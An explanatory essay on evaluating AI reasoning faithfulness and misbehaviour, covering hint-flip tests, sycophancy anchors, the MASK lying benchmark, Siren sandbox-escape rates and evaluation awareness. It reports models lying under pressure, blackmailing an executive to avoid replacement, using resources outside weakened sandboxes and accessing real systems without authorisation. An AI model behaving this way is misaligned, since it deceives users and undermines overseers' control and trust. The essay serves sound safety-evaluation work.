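These studies examine only runs in which the model's final answer was the hinted option. In *Lie to Me*, that excluded about seven in ten of the hinted runs. The hint may have had no effect on many of these excluded runs and a large effect on others. For example, a hint could have raised the probability of the wrong option from 0.02 to 0.40 in a run where the model still answered correctly, and nobody would have checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

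Counting only flipped answers can make a model look more open than it is. Suppose a hint influences a model on 100 questions and flips 30 of the answers. The model's reasoning acknowledges the hint on 24 of those 30 and on 14 of the other 70. The published rate would be 80%, although the model acknowledged the influence on only 38 of the 100 questions. Acknowledgment is plausibly more common when the answer flips, because a model that explicitly considers a hint in its reasoning may be more likely to follow it.

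Random changes in the answer have the opposite effect. Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 0.2 with or without the hint. Two independent runs then have a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of producing what looks like a flip caused by the hint. The hint had no influence, but the evaluator counts reasoning that doesn't mention it as concealment. Young ran each prompt only once, through an online service, where rounding differences can change long reasoning even at temperature zero.

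One of Young's hints, which only moved the wrong option to first place, gives a rough idea of how large this error could be. The models switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3.1%. If chance changes were about as common with the other hints, they would matter most for the one that flipped the fewest answers, a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. That hint produced 650 flips, and the judge counted 35.5% as acknowledged. If 186 of the flips happened by chance and none of those acknowledged the hint, the rate among the rest would be 50%. For the professor's hint, which produced 2,034 flips, the same correction would raise the rate only from 53.9% to 59%. Both corrections are probably too large, since moving an option to first place may have influenced some answers.

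Sampling each prompt many times reduces both errors. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 10% of samples without the hint and 40% with it. About a quarter of the hinted answers would have occurred anyway, so a model that acknowledged every real influence might score only 75%. The sampled rates also show the hint's effect on this question, even though the hinted option may never become the most common answer.

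Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, proposed a graded alternative. They pointed out that a flip test treats a cue as relevant when it moves a probability from 49% to 51% and as irrelevant when it moves one from 1% to 49%. Their measure of impact is half the sum of the absolute changes in the options' probabilities:

impact = ½ Σ_x |P_after(x) − P_before(x)|

With two options, the impact is 0.02 in the first case and 0.48 in the second. They then calculated how strongly the impact correlated with whether the model's explanation mentioned the cue. To score well, a model has to mention influential cues and leave out unimportant ones.

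One study tested Llama 2 models by inserting a random adjective or adverb into each question. When the largest model answered before explaining and the inserted word flipped its answer, the explanation omitted that word in 24.1% of cases on common-sense questions and 29.3% on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The common-sense explanations appeared more faithful by this measure, but they repeated so much of the question that mentioning the word was weak evidence of its influence. The correlation between mention and influence was only 0.083 on the common-sense questions, compared with 0.411 on the other task.

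### How a hint affects the reasoning

A hint can influence reasoning that never mentions it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens by moving pieces of reasoning from one prompt to another. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B each exam question 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of reasoning that gave this answer without mentioning the hint.

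They then cut each chain off after its first sentence, its second, and so on. Each time, they placed the partial chain after the same question without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. In most cases, the rate of the wrong answer rose gradually as they included more of the chain. If one sentence carried the hint's influence, the rate should have jumped at that sentence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint slightly biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a model checking its work, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

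Some rise was inevitable because all the chosen chains ended on the hinted answer. The gradual shape of the rise is more informative, but a similar pattern might appear in chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Comparing the two sets of chains would show how much of the pattern comes from the hint.

A steady bias can change a model's answer without any single sentence of its reasoning having a large effect. Suppose the hinted answer starts at log-odds of −2 against all the others combined, a probability of 12%, and each of 15 sentences adds 0.2 to the log-odds. The final probability is 73%, but no sentence raises it by more than five percentage points, so a reader looking for the sentence where the model was dishonest would not find one.

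Macar and colleagues saw something similar in hiring decisions. They sampled 500 chains of reasoning from Qwen3-8B for each of eight résumés under each of four names. Remarks in the reasoning, such as that the candidate was overqualified, tended to differ between Black women and white men with the same résumé. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

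*Sycophantic Anchors* tracks the log-odds as the model reasons. The researchers tested four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on science questions. Before each question, the model had a conversation in which the user described a personal connection to the topic and then suggested a wrong answer. The researchers used only questions that a model answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. After each sentence of reasoning, they added "the answer is:" and compared the probability of the correct option with the probability of the user's option.

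In one conversation, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about the boundaries of tectonic plates. The log-odds of the correct answer were 5.4 until the fifth sentence, in which the model cited the user's story as a reason to agree. They then fell to −2.4, so the odds went from about 220 to 1 for the correct answer to 11 to 1 against it.

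The researchers call a sentence an anchor if including it lowers the share of continuations with the correct answer by at least 50 percentage points, measured with 20 continuations before and after the sentence. For one model, 87% of the 101 conversations that ended in agreement contained at least one anchor, compared with 13% of the 408 that ended correctly. The researchers counted 1,462 anchors in those 101 conversations, an average of 14 in chains of about 20 sentences. That total is harder to explain, because accuracy cannot fall by 50 points more than twice unless it recovers in between. Either accuracy repeatedly rose and fell by large amounts, or the count used a looser definition.

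The two studies selected different reasoning, which may explain why these drops are sudden while the rise in *Thought Branches* is gradual. Macar and colleagues kept only chains that never mentioned the hint, whereas many of the anchors are sentences in which the model openly defers to the user. A decision to defer can shift the log-odds all at once, while unmentioned influence may have to build up. *Sycophantic Anchors* also describes a gradual build-up, but its evidence covers only the 30 tokens (one to two sentences) before an anchor.

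### Statements that contradict a belief

When a user's opinion flips a model's answer, the model's belief may have changed, or the model may have misstated a belief that stayed the same. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to isolate the second possibility. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the question is yes-or-no.

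A language model identifies the answer in each reply, and a program compares the answers. If the statement under pressure contradicts a consistent neutral answer, the tested model has lied. The neutral answer need not be true, so a model that repeats its own mistake is honest but inaccurate. Evasive replies and examples with inconsistent neutral answers don't count as lies. The pressure prompts leave out new evidence, which could reasonably change the model's belief. A changed statement with an unchanged belief is therefore enough to show lying, whereas the same flip in a sycophancy test would need further explanation.

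Among ten leading models from early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These figures understate how often a clear statement was a lie, because the totals include examples where the model avoided the question or showed no consistent belief. No model was explicitly honest on more than 46% of the examples, so at least 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's examples were of this kind, and at least 37% of its clear statements were lies. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often followed system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew were false.

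The neutral questions are asked in separate conversations, so the benchmark assumes that the pressure doesn't change the model's belief. In support, Ren and colleagues report that models admitted to lying when asked. Uncertain beliefs are a bigger problem, because chance variation can be counted as lying. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time, its replies to three neutral questions agree about half the time. When they do agree, its next answer still differs from them by chance about a fifth of the time. The indirect questions reduce this error but don't remove it. A hand check of 150 examples also matched the automated verdict only 86.4% of the time, so a difference of one or two percentage points between models means little.

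### The case for counting only acts

The case for ignoring near misses is stronger for actions than for statements. Suppose an AI agent's chance of deleting a file rises from 1% to 5%. The owner loses nothing if the agent leaves the file alone, and knowing that the chance was only 5% doesn't help if the agent deletes it. Many such actions also can't be undone, whereas a user can at least question a wrong answer.

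An act also has no obvious equivalent of the answer slot. An agent can delete the same file with many different commands after a long series of steps. By the time it starts to write one of these commands, its earlier reasoning may have already decided whether to delete the file, so the probability of the command is a poor measure of how likely the agent was to reach that point.

The reasons an agent gives can also be a poor guide to what it will do. Macar and colleagues studied a test scenario in which a company plans to replace an AI assistant, and the assistant can blackmail an executive to prevent it. They took 20 chains of reasoning from each of four models, all ending in blackmail, and sampled 100 continuations from each sentence. Removing statements about self-preservation hardly changed what the models did next, while removing plans had more effect. An evaluator who scored the reasoning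 by how strongly a model expressed a wish to survive would have learned little about how likely it was to blackmail.

### Rates of covert action

Even when only acts count, the evaluator must decide which ones. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. The models do routine work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. The researchers deliberately weaken the sandbox and place something useful outside it. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the test covers 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The test distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable belief that this is allowed.

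The table compares these results with a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Mythos 5 had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs.

| Model and test | What counts as an act | Sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2, Siren | Reaching outside, or trying to | Over 1,700 scenarios | 21–32% |
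| Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2, Siren | Unauthorised use | Over 1,700 scenarios | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.1, Siren | Unauthorised use | Over 1,700 scenarios | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5, Siren | Unauthorised use | Over 1,700 scenarios | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5, AISI test | Unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations | 43 runs | 21% |

The newest models' rate is at least a fifth under the broadest definition and less than a fiftieth under the narrowest. Counting all use, including use that a model could reasonably have thought was allowed, would give a rate between the two. Under the narrowest definition, the newest models' rate is at most about a sixteenth of Mythos 5's.

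The AISI rate is much less certain than the Siren rates. Nine cases in 43 runs are compatible with a true rate from 10% to 36%. A Siren rate of 0.6% in 1,700 scenarios is about ten cases. If the scenarios were independent, the true rate would lie between about 0.3% and 1.1%, but they share 26 sandboxes, so the uncertainty is larger.

Rates from everyday monitoring can look far lower because they use a different denominator. Anthropic's September system card reports that one class of unwanted action occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single model output, and an agent may produce hundreds during one task. The denominator matters even more in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company first found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems in about 141,000 transcripts where it thought Claude could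 have reached the internet. It later found a fourth, then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Most of those 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for such access, so dividing four by the total would make the incidents seem misleadingly rare.

### Zero acts and long tasks

A model that commits no unauthorised acts in a test may still commit many in deployment. In Siren, unauthorised use fell to 0% for five of the models with a combination of system prompts that explained the sandbox's rules, tools for reporting flaws and an automatic check on commands. By the confidence bound described earlier, if a model has no cases in 1,700 independent scenarios, its true rate could still be as high as 0.18%, or about 1,800 cases in a million similar tasks. Ordinary tasks should cause fewer, because Siren's scenarios are deliberately tempting. Forecasts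 like those of Jones and colleagues extend such a bound to larger deployments by using graded probabilities, which a count of zero doesn't provide.

Small probabilities also add up over the steps of a single task. The table shows the chance of at least one act when each step has the same independent risk.

| Risk per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
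| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Suppose an evaluator tests 300 separate steps and sees no deceptive acts. The risk per step could still be as high as 1%, which would mean a 63% chance of at least one act during a 100-step task. If the evaluator instead ran 300 complete tasks of 100 steps each and saw no acts, the risk per task would be at most about 1%. That takes 30,000 steps, and tests of single steps would need about as many to support the same limit.

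Steps in a real task are not independent, and this can lower the total. If a tenth of all tasks carry a risk of 1 in 100 per step and the rest carry none, the average risk per step is still 1 in 1,000. But over 1,000 steps, only about 10% of tasks would include an act, compared with 63% if every task carried the average risk. The total can also rise if one unauthorised step makes the next more likely. Testing complete tasks captures both effects, which multiplying up from single steps would miss.

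Because risk compounds across steps, a probability shift too small to change any single decision can also matter over a whole task. Suppose a cue, such as an urgent deadline, adds 1.5 to the log-odds of an unauthorised act at every step, raising the risk per step from 0.10% to 0.45%. Under greedy decoding, the model would not take the act with or without the cue. At temperature 1, the chance of at least one such act over 100 independent steps would rise from 10% to 36%.

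### When a model suspects a test

All these rates come from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal states during Anthropic's behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the analysis linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour.

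The possible error grows quickly with the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. If that share is a, and the model never misbehaves when it is suspicious, then

rate when unsuspecting = observed rate / (1 − a)

If the model suspects a test in 43% of runs (a = 43%), an observed rate of 1.6% would mean a rate of 2.8% among runs without suspicion. If a were 96%, only 12 of 300 runs would be free of suspicion. Even if none of those 12 included an act, the rate could be as high as 22%, compared with about 1% if all 300 counted. This is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior.

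Suspicion could also make acts more common, if a model thinks that nothing in a test has real consequences. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude's prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to real systems. If Claude believed the prompt, it might have taken actions it would otherwise have avoided.

To find out which way the effect goes, evaluators can treat signs of a test as a cue and run the same tasks with and without them. Counting acts isn't enough when they are rare. If the true rates were 0.1% with the signs and 0.5% without them, 300 runs in each condition would produce 0.3 and 1.5 acts on average, too few to distinguish the rates. If evaluators can identify the decisive step in advance and read the model's probability of taking the act there, averaging that probability over the same runs could reveal the fivefold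 difference even if no act occurs.
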